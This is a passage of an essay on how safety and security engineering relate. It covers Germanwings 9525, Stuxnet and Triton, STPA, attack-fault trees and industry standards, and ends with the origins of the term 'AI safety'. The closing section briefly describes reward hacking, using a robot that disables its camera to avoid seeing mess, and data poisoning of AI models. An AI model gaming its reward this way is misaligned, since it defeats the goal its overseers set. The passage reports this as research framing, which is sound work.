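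Estimates also go out of date. Once attackers discover a hole, they may exploit it intensively until someone closes it, so the rate of past break-ins is a poor guide to the next month. Clements and StJohn-Green cite the flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in both safety and security systems. When such a flaw becomes public, the risk jumps even though the software hasn't changed. Menon and Vidalis add that the probability of an attack depends partly on its consequences, since a bigger reward attracts more attackers. For example, who the patient is doesn't affect how fast a pump's bearings wear out, but it can affect how likely someone is to attack the pump. In the formula that adds up $p_i s_i$, a higher severity $s_i$ can therefore raise $p_i$ as well.

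### Measures that conflict

An electric lock on a building's exit shows how safety and security can conflict. If the lock opens when the power fails, people can escape a fire, but a thief can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, it keeps the thief out but may trap people inside. Many buildings use a door that always opens from the inside but needs a key from the outside, which works because the people escaping are inside and the thief is outside.

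Safety and security are harder to reconcile when software needs updating. Security engineers want to close a known hole quickly, but safety engineers have to show that the changed system is still safe. Menon and Vidalis note that the more critical the system, the more thorough this revalidation must be. For example, the maker of an infusion pump might learn that its pumps accept commands from any device on the network. A patch written overnight could disturb the dose calculation, but three months of testing would leave patients exposed in the meantime.

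Redundancy can add points of attack. Parts from several suppliers are less likely to share a defect, but each supplier is another company that an attacker could infiltrate. In a plant where each of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, an attacker can stop production by fooling either one.

Menon and Vidalis list many other conflicts. Some methods of protecting encryption add random delays so that an eavesdropper cannot learn anything from the timing, but safety engineers need to know the longest time a computation can take. After a break-in, the security team may want to disconnect the affected computer at once, even though the rest of the plant depends on it. They may also let an attack continue so that they can learn about the attacker, whereas nobody gains from letting an accident continue.

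Menon and Vidalis propose settling such conflicts by adding a layer of protection for whichever loses out, safety or security. For example, the hospital could take the pump off the network while the maker tests the patch, and have nurses set the rate by hand. This is sensible where a spare layer exists, though they had not yet tried it in a case study. The extra layer can also fail, as it did with an airliner's cockpit door.

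### Germanwings flight 9525

After the hijackings of 11 September 2001, American officials, manufacturers and airline crews agreed to strengthen cockpit doors immediately. They judged the safety risks small compared with the danger of another hijacking, according to *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA. International rules later required doors that resist gunfire, grenade shrapnel and forced entry, and that either pilot can lock from their seat.

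The designers also allowed for accidents. On the Airbus A320 that Germanwings flew, the door unlocked if its power supply failed. If both pilots collapsed, a crew member outside could enter an emergency code. A buzzer then sounded in the cockpit for 15 seconds, and if nobody responded, the door unlocked for five seconds. But a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal the code, so the designers let whoever was at the controls refuse entry by moving a switch to LOCK. This disabled the keypad for five minutes, and the pilot could repeat it.

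On 24 March 2015 flight 9525 left Barcelona for Düsseldorf with 144 passengers and six crew. At 9:30 UTC the captain left the cockpit. About 30 seconds later the co-pilot changed the autopilot's target altitude from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest it would accept, and the aircraft began to descend. At 9:34 someone used the buzzer to ask to come in. Four calls on the cabin telephone followed, with knocking and a muffled voice asking for the door to be opened. Civilian controllers and the military called the aircraft 14 times in total, but the co-pilot never answered. From 9:39 the recorder picked up violent blows on the door. At 9:41 the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. BEA found no fault in the aircraft's systems that could have contributed.

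The co-pilot had recovered from severe depression in 2009 and held a medical certificate that a relapse would invalidate. He fell ill again in December 2014, and two weeks before the crash a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither he nor his doctors told the airline or the aviation authorities. He probably feared losing his licence, he had no insurance against the lost income, and German rules left doctors unsure when they could break confidentiality. On the outbound flight on the morning of the crash, while the captain was out of the cockpit, he briefly selected an altitude of 100 feet several times, which BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal. BEA attributes the crash to his deliberate act and to a medical system that relied on pilots to report themselves.

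That medical system rested on a redundancy calculation. Aviation doctors use a "1% rule", under which a pilot may fly if the chance of a medical condition incapacitating him is at most 1% a year. The calculation starts from a tolerable rate of one fatal accident from this cause in a billion flying hours. It allows ten times as many incapacitations, because at most a tenth of a flight is critical, and 100 times as many again, because the other pilot will fail to take over at most once in 100 cases:

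$$10^{-9} \times 10 \times 100 = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

The limit of 1% a year on a pilot's risk of medical incapacitation comes from multiplying an hourly limit of one in a million by the roughly 10,000 hours in a year. The hourly limit allows a factor of 100 for a second pilot who can take over, and a factor of ten because incapacitation is most dangerous in only about a tenth of the flight. The factor of 100 assumes that the second pilot is in the cockpit and that the first is not working against him. BEA, the French air accident investigator, therefore argues that the limit should be at least 100 times stricter, 0.01% a year, for mental disorders that could lead to a deliberate crash, though it doubts that doctors could achieve this. The factor of ten is also questionable in such cases, since a pilot acting on purpose can begin his descent in the calmest part of the flight.

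The door also failed as a security measure, because the co-pilot acted deliberately and the door was designed to stop attackers outside the cockpit. The crash therefore can't be blamed solely on security taking priority over safety. BEA found that the rule-makers had never fully considered a threat from inside. There had been a warning 16 months earlier, when a captain alone in the cockpit of a LAM airliner set the aircraft to descend into the ground in Namibia while someone knocked on the door, and 33 people died.

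A weaker door might not have saved flight 9525. On an EgyptAir flight in 1999, the captain got back into the cockpit and fought for control, but the co-pilot kept pushing the nose down and all 217 people on board died. On a JetBlue flight in 2012, the danger was outside the door. The captain became incoherent, left the cockpit, and then tried to enter his code to get back in. His co-pilot told passengers to restrain him and landed safely.

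Three days after the Germanwings crash, the European regulator recommended that two authorised people be in the cockpit at all times. The BEA thought a flight attendant might deter a suicidal pilot or open the door, but warned that admitting another person could also create a security risk. It considered fingerprint locks, keys that pilots could take with them when they left the cockpit, and moving the door behind the lavatory, but wrote that "a door cannot address a risk that could be present from both sides." It recommended none of these changes, because it considered hijacking the greater threat and each change either weakened security or added cost for little security benefit.

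### Does security belong to safety engineering?

In December 2016, safety engineers on a mailing list argued, under the heading *Safety and Cybersecurity*, about whether the two could be kept apart in industrial plants. German guidance treated protecting safety functions differently from protecting ordinary operations, which some in the industry called counterproductive. Martyn Thomas (2016) replied that security had always been part of safety, which is why dangerous sites have fences and guards and screen their staff. Alexander Much, who works on car software, wrote that "safety without security" does not exist, though security without safety might.

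Thierry Coq (2016) thought that if a system has a safe state to fall back on, as he believed trains do because they can stop, engineers could build separate safety and operating systems and protect each separately. He found this separation less useful for an aircraft in flight or a reactor's cooling pumps. Drew Rae (2016) objected that even a stopped train may be in a tunnel, on fire, or in the path of another train. Attackers can also exploit the fail-safe design by making the safety function register signs of a fault, so that it keeps halting the service. Rae expected operators under pressure to restart the service with less protection.

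Protecting the safety functions is not enough either. Ladkin (2016) argues in *The Intertwining of Safety and Security* that they can be perfect and uncompromised and still fail to keep the risk from an intruder acceptable. The SIL 3 shut-off in the reactor example held accidents to one in 50,000 years because the reactor overheated only once in ten years. If an intruder can make it overheat every week, the same uncompromised shut-off will allow an accident about every 96 years.

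Ladkin's argument supports Thomas on responsibility. A safety engineer cannot call a reactor safe without considering who might overheat it. But that responsibility does not make safety engineers good at thinking like intruders, and the Germanwings cockpit door had been through both safety and security reviews.

### What each field's methods miss

A safety analyst who treats an attacker as a source of random failure will usually underestimate him. Safety analysis also tends to assume that the system stays as designed, while an intruder may change it. Clements and StJohn-Green warn against holding security reviews on the same schedule as safety reviews, because a new attack on a different industry may justify another security review the next day.

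Security methods can miss accidents just as badly. The nurse who types 50 instead of 5.0 on an infusion pump has permission to set the rate, and nobody has altered her command on its way to the motor, so a security engineer looking for breaches will find none. Similarly, there was no attacker to put in a threat model when the silo elevator dropped its missile. Clements and StJohn-Green add that security teams often concentrate on protecting information, and may spend more on a system that holds documents than on one that keeps a reactor cool.

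Distrusting statistics is often wise when dealing with attackers, but it would be a harmful habit in maintenance. A hospital that knows how often its pumps break down can work out how many spares to keep, and would gain nothing by treating each breakdown as possible sabotage. Secrecy can also do harm. Security teams have good reason to limit what they publish about a vulnerability that others have not yet fixed, while safety engineers share reports of accidents and near misses widely. If a hospital kept quiet about the mistyped overdose, other hospitals would go on using the same keypad.

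## Methods and standards that treat safety and security together

A nurse's slip and an intruder's command can cause the same overdose, so engineers have looked for ways to study accidents and attacks together. Computing researchers began with the vocabulary. In 1980 two professional bodies formed a committee on the terms of fault-tolerant computing, the design of computers that keep working when something in them goes wrong. A 1992 book that grew out of this work added security to the vocabulary. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), is the best-known version of that vocabulary.

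### A common vocabulary for breakdowns and attacks

In this vocabulary, dependability is the umbrella term for reliability, availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. A system is dependable if it avoids failing more often or more severely than people can accept. Security combines confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it shares the last two with dependability. If the dose limits stored in an infusion pump change when they shouldn't, the pump has lost integrity, whether the cause was a faulty memory chip or an intruder.

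Avizienis and colleagues describe a chain from fault to error to failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a programming mistake in the pump's dose calculation. It can lie dormant for years, until a nurse enters an unusual body weight and the calculation puts a wrong number in the pump's memory. That number is an error, a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. If a second check rejects the number, the patient is unaffected. Otherwise the motor runs at the wrong rate, which is a failure.

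An attack follows the same chain. Suppose the pump accepts commands from any device on the network. That is a fault that its designers introduced without malice. The intruder's command is a second fault, malicious and external, and it can do damage only because of the first. Avizienis and colleagues compare this to radiation disturbing unshielded hardware. They classify faults by eight two-way distinctions, including natural or human-made, hardware or software, and malicious or not. This gives $2^8 = 256$ combinations, but most are impossible. For example, a natural fault cannot be malicious. They identified 31 likely combinations, of which six are malicious.

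Treating malice as one of eight properties of a fault helps designers, because a check that catches a wrong number in memory works however the number got there. This classification doesn't help anyone estimate how often attacks will occur. Avizienis and colleagues wrote that researchers had not yet agreed on how to measure dependability and security.

Avizienis and colleagues also define failure and safety differently from many engineers. They count it as a failure when a system meets its specification but the specification was wrong. By that definition, the silo elevator that dropped its missile did fail, although they concede that people may recognise such a failure only after it has happened. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences, which is narrower than ISO/IEC Guide 51's freedom from intolerable risk. A pump that often bruises patients could be unsafe under Guide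 51 without causing any catastrophe.

### Stuxnet and Triton

Two attacks on industrial plants gave engineers a more practical reason to work together. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, targeted the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found two attack routines in Stuxnet's code, and the more complex one targeted the plant's protection system.

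The centrifuges were an obsolete design that Iran never managed to run reliably. But Iran could build them faster than they broke, so its engineers designed the plant to keep running around the broken ones. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, three valves cut it off from the others, and workers replaced it. If several centrifuges in a group were cut off, the gas pressure in that group rose, and an exhaust valve released it. Stuxnet took over the controllers that operated these valves. The malware controlled when the plant's own program ran, and during an attack it cut that program off from the real sensors and valves. The attack was meant to let the pressure rise until it damaged the rotors.

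The later, simpler attack changed the speed of the rotors. According to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), the malware would speed the rotors up for 15 minutes, wait about 27 days, and then slow them down for 50 minutes. It also switched off the warnings and safety controls that should have alerted the operators.

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of those installed. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could well be responsible, though they could not prove it. Poor manufacturing, another explanation they considered, would not account for why the machines had lasted so long before breaking. Langner notes that nobody outside knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Sabotage was harder to spot because as many as a tenth of the plant's centrifuges could break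 in a normal year, so operators were used to seeing some out of action.

In 2017, the Triton malware attacked equipment that exists only for safety. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the attackers entered the network of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East and reached the controllers that shut the plant down in an emergency. Hart Energy reports that the plant had earlier been named as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. The attackers altered the controllers' software in memory, which gave them complete remote control of the safety system.

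But the malware had bugs. Several safety controllers detected an anomaly, and the plant automatically went into a safe state. Investigators looking into that shutdown discovered the attack. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* mentions two emergency shutdowns and alleges that the malware was designed to make the system behave unsafely while appearing normal. American prosecutors have charged an employee of a Russian defence research institute, but the charges remain allegations.

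The controllers' fault detection saved the plant, but only because the attackers had made programming mistakes. The FBI now advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks, lock the controllers in cabinets, and display an alarm whenever a controller's key is in the programming position. Safety engineers know what that key does, but they had less reason than security engineers to worry that an attacker might exploit it.

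### STPA on an aircraft's brakes

STPA, Leveson's method for finding unsafe control actions, can cover attacks as well as accidents. Leveson illustrates the method with an airliner's wheel brakes.

The analysts start by listing the hazards: the aircraft may slow down too little after landing, brake unevenly and swerve towards something, or brake during take-off after passing the speed at which stopping is more dangerous than continuing. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the brakes. The pilots give instructions to a computer, which controls the hydraulics that press the brakes, while sensors report the speed of the wheels and whether the aircraft is on the ground. The pilots can also bypass the computer and brake directly.

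For each command in the diagram, the analysts ask when giving it, or not giving it, would lead to one of the hazards. Pilots are busy at touchdown, so they can set the brakes in advance to come on automatically. If the computer then does not brake during the landing, that is an unsafe control action.

Next the analysts work out why that could happen. The anti-skid system may briefly produce a speed reading of zero, causing the computer to register the aircraft as stopped. The computer may also register the aircraft as still in the air because the wheels are sliding on a wet runway and turning too slowly, a crosswind landing produces contradictory signals, or a sensor has failed. Only the failed sensor is a component failure, so an analysis that looked only for component failures would miss the other causes.

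Leveson brings in security only at this last stage. The analysts go back over the causes and ask how an adversary could produce the same effect:

| What goes wrong | An accidental cause | What an adversary could do |
|---|---|---|
| The wheel speed reading is too low | The wheels slide on water | Send false readings |
| The reading arrives late | A filter in the software delays it | Flood the computer with messages |
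| No reading arrives | A sensor fails | Block the signal or cut the sensor's power |
| The computer sends the command but the brakes do not respond | An earlier command switched them to another mode | Send a false command to switch the mode |

The analysis also covers the pilots. If the computer develops a fault, they should switch it off, but they may leave it on because that step is missing from their procedures.

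Leveson argues that whether harm is intended matters little to the designer, since one defence often works against both accidents and attacks. In her analysis of Stuxnet, a mechanical limit on the speed of the centrifuges would have protected them from both a software mistake and the malware. This is a good argument for mechanical limits, because malware cannot switch them off as Stuxnet did the plant's electronic safety controls. But a speed limit would not have stopped the other Stuxnet attack, which used excessive pressure. A team using STPA could have listed excessive pressure as a separate hazard, but only if they had thought of it.

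The table also makes an attack look more like an accident than it is. An adversary can do several of the things in the right-hand column at once, and can wait until the runway is wet to do them. After filling in the table, the analysts still need a threat model to decide which entries are worth spending money on.

Leveson can treat security as part of safety because she defines safety as freedom from any loss that matters to the system's stakeholders, whatever its cause. These losses can include a failed space mission or a damaged reputation. Guide 51 covers fewer kinds of loss, so under its definition the theft of a secret flight plan would be a security problem but not necessarily a safety problem.

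### Fault trees and attack trees

Some engineers prefer methods that give a number, such as fault trees, which date from the early 1960s. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event at the top and branches down into its possible causes. Under an AND gate, all the causes must occur together to produce the event above, and under an OR gate any one of them is enough. Security specialists began using the same kind of diagram in the 1990s to show the steps of an attack, and an attack-fault tree combines the two kinds of tree.

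Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, use the example of a drone that searches fields for hidden animals before the harvest. The event at the top is that the drone crashes into a person. This happens if a rotor is damaged, with probability 0.7, or if the drone goes out of control. It goes out of control if the software miscalculates its path, with probability 0.2, or if messages to it get lost, with probability 0.5. These numbers are only for illustration, and nobody would fly such a drone. If the causes are independent, the probability that at least one occurs is one minus the probability that none does:

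$$P(\text{out of control}) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$$

$$P(\text{crash}) = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.88$$

Messages can also get lost because an attacker floods the drone's control system with traffic. To do so, he has to identify the components that receive messages and then generate enough traffic to overwhelm them. Suppose that he succeeds at the first step with probability 0.5 and at the second with probability 0.4. The steps are under an AND gate, so an attempt succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. If someone is certain to try, the rest of the tree becomes:

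$$P(\text{messages lost}) = 1 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.6$$

$$P(\text{out of control}) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.4 = 0.68$$

$$P(\text{crash}) = 1 - 0.3 \times 0.32 = 0.904$$

The attack barely changes the result, because the drone was likely to crash anyway. A more realistic drone might suffer a damaged rotor on one flight in 10,000, a miscalculation on two and lost messages on five. Without attacks, it crashes on about eight flights in 10,000. If attackers succeed on one flight in 10,000, the figure rises to about nine. If they succeed on one flight in 100, it rises to about 108. The more reliable the drone, the more the result depends on the attack probability, and testing the drone can't show how many people want to attack it.

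Pekaric and colleagues take their attack probabilities from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, a public service that estimates how likely it is that someone will exploit a known software vulnerability. They convert each score into a rate of attack:

$$\lambda = -\frac{\ln(1 - \text{score})}{30 \text{ days}}$$

Pekaric and colleagues' formula uses a period of 30 days, so a score of 0.1 gives an average of 285 days until a successful attack. But they also describe the score as the chance of exploitation within 12 months of a vulnerability's disclosure, which would make the average about nine and a half years. Whichever period is right, the score concerns attacks anywhere in the world, and a farmer's drone may be more or less attractive than the average target. They accept that such estimates are extremely difficult. They recommend ignoring the absolute result and watching whether it rises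 or falls as the system changes or people discover new vulnerabilities.

Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis*, point out that analysts usually calculate OR gates differently in fault trees and attack trees, so anyone who combines the two has to choose a rule. Suppose there are two ways to break into a building, which succeed with probabilities 0.5 and 0.4. The fault-tree rule gives a combined probability of 0.7, which suits a burglar who will try both. The usual attack-tree rule gives 0.5, the higher of the two, which suits a burglar who gets one try and picks the better route.

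Trees are also useful without numbers, because they show which combinations of events are enough to cause the event at the top. Some researchers have argued that an attack is unlikely to cause trouble if it also needs several rare accidents to happen. This is true only if the attacker can neither cause the accidents nor wait for them.

Trees for real systems soon become too big to draw by hand. Pekaric and colleagues built a tool that searches a public database of about 272,400 known vulnerabilities and attaches the relevant ones to a fault tree. For their drone, it found 77 vulnerabilities, and a fault tree with 33 nodes grew into an attack-fault tree with 1,845. A tree that size would be tedious to check by hand, and it still omits any weakness that isn't in the database unless an expert adds it.

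### Four relations between requirements

Kriaa's work on joint modelling, the source of the distinction between accident and malice, also identified four ways in which safety and security requirements can be related. One can depend on the other, as when a pump's dose limit protects patients only if intruders cannot change it. They can reinforce each other, as when fault detection helped reveal the Triton attack. They can conflict, as when a lock keeps out burglars but traps people in a fire. Or they can be independent, like the strength of a pump's stand and the secrecy of the patient's name.

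Kolb and colleagues modelled the lock in various formal notations to see how well each could express these relations. In one of them, Event-B, engineers write down rules that the design must always obey. Let $d = 1$ mean that the door is open, $f = 1$ that there is a fire, and $b = 1$ that there is a burglar. The rules are:

$$f = 1 \Rightarrow d = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b = 1 \Rightarrow d = 0$$

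If a fire and a burglary happened together, the door would have to be open and closed at once. The design can obey both rules only if the two events never coincide, which Kolb and colleagues call an unrealistic assumption. A burglar can create nearly the same situation by setting off the fire alarm to release the lock. The usual remedy is a door that needs a key only from the outside, which amounts to replacing $d$ with two variables, one for each direction. The notation exposes the conflict, but an engineer still has to come up with the remedy.

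Only five of the 14 approaches that Kolb and colleagues surveyed could fully express all four relations. None introduced a new way of modelling how safety and security interact or a new measure of the trade-off between them. Most of the examples were small. The tree for an oil pipeline, one of the more realistic examples, had about two dozen gates. Kolb and colleagues concluded that the interactions were still "ill-understood". *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (2025), which adds countermeasures to the trees, cites a later survey that found the same gap.

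### Security-informed safety cases

Another way to join the two fields is to keep their methods separate and look for places where a security problem would undermine a conclusion about safety. Many industries present that conclusion as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use and setting.

The maker of an infusion pump might claim that the pump can never exceed the limit set by the pharmacist. The argument is that the software compares every command with the limit, and the evidence is a set of test results. This assumes that the limit in the pump's memory is the one the pharmacist entered. If anyone on the hospital network can change it, the argument fails, even though the test results are still accurate. In a security-informed safety case, the maker looks for such assumptions and supports each one with evidence, for instance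 by showing that the pump accepts a new limit only with the pharmacist's digital signature.

The approach has a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on a Chinese word that covers both safety and security, warns against taking the slogan to mean that the two are the same. A security problem may defeat a safety argument, but safety and security are still different things. The slogan is also too broad if taken literally. A drug pump that leaks patients' names is insecure, but the leak gives no reason to doubt that the pump delivers the right dose.

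Nikita Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, developed a similar idea into a full process. The safety and security teams work separately but meet at agreed points to exchange specific information. At one meeting, the security team might report that an intruder could alter the pump's limit, and the safety team would trace how that would affect its safety argument. Johnson tried parts of the process in case studies, including one on an insulin pump, and found that it had "some utility". She also found obstacles that diagrams cannot remove, such as unclear responsibilities and poor procedures for deciding who may accept a risk.

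Separate teams with fixed meeting points suit organisations that already have two departments, but the teams must know in advance what to tell each other. A security engineer may not report a harmless-looking setting because he doesn't know that a safety argument depends on it.

### How standards divide the work

Industrial standards also mostly keep safety and security in separate processes, with some coordination between them. In factories and chemical plants, IEC 61508 covers protective equipment and IEC 62443 covers the security of control systems. Under the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, engineers who identify a foreseeable malicious act in their hazard analysis should then analyse the threat, using IEC 62443 as a guide.

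Both standards have four levels, and it is easy to assume that they match:

| Level | IEC 61508: a seldom-used protective function may fail at most | IEC 62443: the system should withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 10 demands | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Once in 100 demands | Deliberate attackers with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | Once in 1,000 demands | Attackers with sophisticated means and knowledge of industrial control systems |
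| 4 | Once in 10,000 demands | Attackers who also have extensive resources and strong motivation |

A safety integrity level specifies how likely a system is to fail, and a security level specifies the kind of attacker it should withstand. A shut-off can reach level 3 for safety but only level 1 for security. It would then rarely break down but would offer little resistance to attackers like those behind Triton, who wrote their malware for one particular model of controller.

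For cars, ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers their cybersecurity. *Towards Effective Safety and Cybersecurity Co-engineering in Critical Domains* (Babeshko, Illiashenko and Di Giandomenico, 2023) describes ISO 26262 as protecting the surroundings from the car's malfunctions and ISO/SAE 21434 as protecting the car's assets from its surroundings. This is close to Boehm's distinction by the direction of harm, but some cases involve harm in both directions, such as a hacker disabling the brakes. ISO/SAE 21434 covers these by requiring analysts to rate an attack's possible safety, financial, operational and privacy damage separately. The security team can then take its safety rating from colleagues who have already studied the effects of brake failure.

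Babeshko and colleagues propose further links, including a shared test plan and a shared incident response plan. They add that ISO/SAE 21434 sets out what companies must do but gives limited guidance on how to do it, and that its approach to risk assessment is still controversial.

In aviation, DO-326A, published in Europe as ED-202A, covers deliberate and unauthorised electronic interference that could affect an aircraft's safety. Safety engineers assess how serious each failure would be for the aircraft, and security engineers look for attacks that could cause it. The narrow scope keeps the work manageable. It excludes the theft of passengers' card numbers, as long as the flight is unaffected. It also excludes the Germanwings crash, because the co-pilot who caused it was authorised to operate the autopilot.

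The nuclear industry has a standard for coordinating safety and security, IEC 62859. According to Babeshko and colleagues' summary of the nuclear rules, designers who add a feature for safety should check whether it would also help against an attack, and periodic tests of safety functions must not weaken security. But Babeshko and colleagues found no specific requirements for the stage at which engineers build the system, and no general method for combining safety and security checks when they test it.

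According to Babeshko and colleagues, standards in most industries usually identify points at which the safety and security teams should coordinate, but don't explain in detail how to do it. A standard can therefore require a company's safety and security engineers to meet without specifying what they should do when they disagree. In 2023, several of the documents that covered both fields were still drafts or technical reports.

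### Does joint work pay off?

Leveson reports that researchers and companies have compared her approach with conventional methods about a hundred times, and that it came out ahead every time. This record is strong but hard to interpret, because she developed the method, STPA, herself and doesn't say in her summary what counted as better. If better means finding more ways for things to go wrong, STPA has a built-in advantage, since its analysts look for many other problems as well as component failures. A longer list is valuable only if it contains dangers that matter and that someone can act on. Her total also mixes comparisons of STPA as a safety method with comparisons of the integrated approach to safety and security, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from treating safety and security together.

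Google's trial of STPA gives a better idea of the effort involved. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four other major incidents. That is a large benefit for less than a year of one engineer's work. But the trial concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate of what it would have prevented was made in hindsight.

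There is less evidence that treating safety and security together saves money. MERgE's *Project Deliverable D3.4.4* (2016), from a European industrial research project, reported that companies still handled safety and security separately, and described a "major opportunity" to share methods and tools and gain more assurance at limited cost. Seven years later, Babeshko and colleagues wrote that there were "no practical confirmations" that co-engineering reduces effort and costs. They included this in a list of obstacles, without testing it themselves, and also warned there that addressing security from the start of a project can add expense and delay. The lack of confirmed savings is compatible with Leveson's result, because a joint analysis may find more problems and take longer.

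*Towards Safety and Security Co-engineering* lists the lack of established metrics as one of the obstacles to progress in the field. An engineer can count the hours that two teams spend, but it is harder to estimate the value of finding a conflict before the plant is built.

Recent evaluations have relied partly on expert opinion. Pekaric and colleagues showed their drone tool to seven researchers, most stronger in safety than in security. Six rated the overall approach relevant or very relevant. One considered it applicable and six were neutral, but they answered that question before hearing how the tool combines the trees. One researcher questioned relying on the calculated figures at all, because many successful attacks never enter a public database. The workshop did not compare the tool with separate safety and security analyses of the same drone.

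A more informative trial would give several pairs of teams the same plant design and the same number of hours. In half of the pairs, the two teams would work together, and in the other half they would work separately. Independent engineers would then score the hazards, attacks and conflicts each pair found, without knowing whether its teams had worked together. To test the claim about cost as well, the organisers could plant known problems in the design and measure how long each pair took to find them.

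## How the three words came to be used in AI

Engineers had been distinguishing safety from reliability for half a century by the time "AI safety" became the name of a research field. The small community that popularised the name came from outside missile programmes and chemical plants, and feared that an AI more intelligent than humans might escape human control and kill everyone.

### From extinction to accidents

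*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), their concerns became prominent from the mid-2000s. "Safety" then meant protecting humanity from a powerful AI, whether the danger came from a flaw in the system or an unforeseen interaction. It had little to do with human attackers, the main concern of computer security.

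*Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) includes a timeline of the institutions and funding that followed. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which focused mainly on AI. In 2015 many AI experts signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a charity, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for this research. A doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), called "AI safety" an "umbrella term" in a passage on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential.

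That same year Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and several colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper gave the field a technical agenda that did not depend on believing in superintelligence. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design, and used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal is only to remove dirt (a negative side effect). If it is rewarded whenever it sees no mess, it might switch off its camera (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check everything it does, so it has to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight). It should try new ways of mopping, but not on an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in a factory might be dangerous in an office (distributional shift).

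A safety engineer would recognise some of these accidents. The robot with the vase did what its goal specified, much like the silo elevator whose designers had thought only about lifting. Amodei and his colleagues also treated security as a separate but closely related field. Others soon divided the fields differently. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that Dan Hendrycks and others placed many security problems under safety in an influential 2021 agenda, while some security specialists consider safety a part of security.

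The older meaning survived alongside the new one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) used "existential safety" for work on extinction and deliberately left out many other safety and social issues. A year later, *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) described AI safety as a young community formed to confront the risk of extinction, with workshops at the big AI conferences but no conference of its own. Someone who worked on "AI safety" around 2020 might therefore have been studying small accidents, such as a robot breaking a vase, threats to civilisation, or both.

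### The engineers' complaint

In November 2018 a member of the safety engineers' mailing list pointed out the website of a researcher who worked on AI safety. The site divided the subject into short-term work on problems such as data poisoning, biased models and models whose workings nobody can interpret; mid-term work, including preventing unwanted side effects and keeping systems under control; and long-term work on superintelligence.

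In *AI and safety*, Ladkin (2018) replied that nothing in this list was connected to the injury, environmental harm or damage to things that safety engineers try to prevent. He asked, "I wonder, are they really talking about reliability?" and said that he and his colleagues had been pointing out this confusion for three decades.

Ladkin was right that the list named no injury or damage, but only some of its items are reliability problems. A model that copes badly with unfamiliar inputs may well be unreliable. Data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data, is a security problem. So is "training set inference", in which an outsider works out from a model's answers what data it was trained on. The model can still do its job perfectly while this happens. Side effects can come from a system that meets its specification, as in the vase example. The website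 had grouped reliability, security and safety problems together as safety, so the confusion was wider than Ladkin suspected.

Five years later, Khlaaf (2023), a safety engineer, criticised alignment in more detail in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She argues that "this system should follow human values" is a requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety engineers ask what harm could follow even if the system does it. In her example, a self-driving car is required to move into the correct lane before a turn. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or swerve at more than two metres per second squared. A car could meet the first requirement and still cause a crash by violating the second.

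An alignment researcher could answer that people value not being hit by cars, so a fully aligned car would also be safe. Khlaaf responds that good intentions do not remove the need for a risk assessment, because complex systems cause harms their designers never considered. Her point holds as long as nobody can write down human values completely enough to include every lane boundary.

### Concept creep

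By 2023 governments were using "AI safety" for a much wider range of problems. A discussion paper for that year's AI Safety Summit, held in Britain, sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control and societal harms, which included bias and disruption to labour markets. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, urged the government to adopt an "expansive" definition that would cover even poor working conditions for people who help produce AI.

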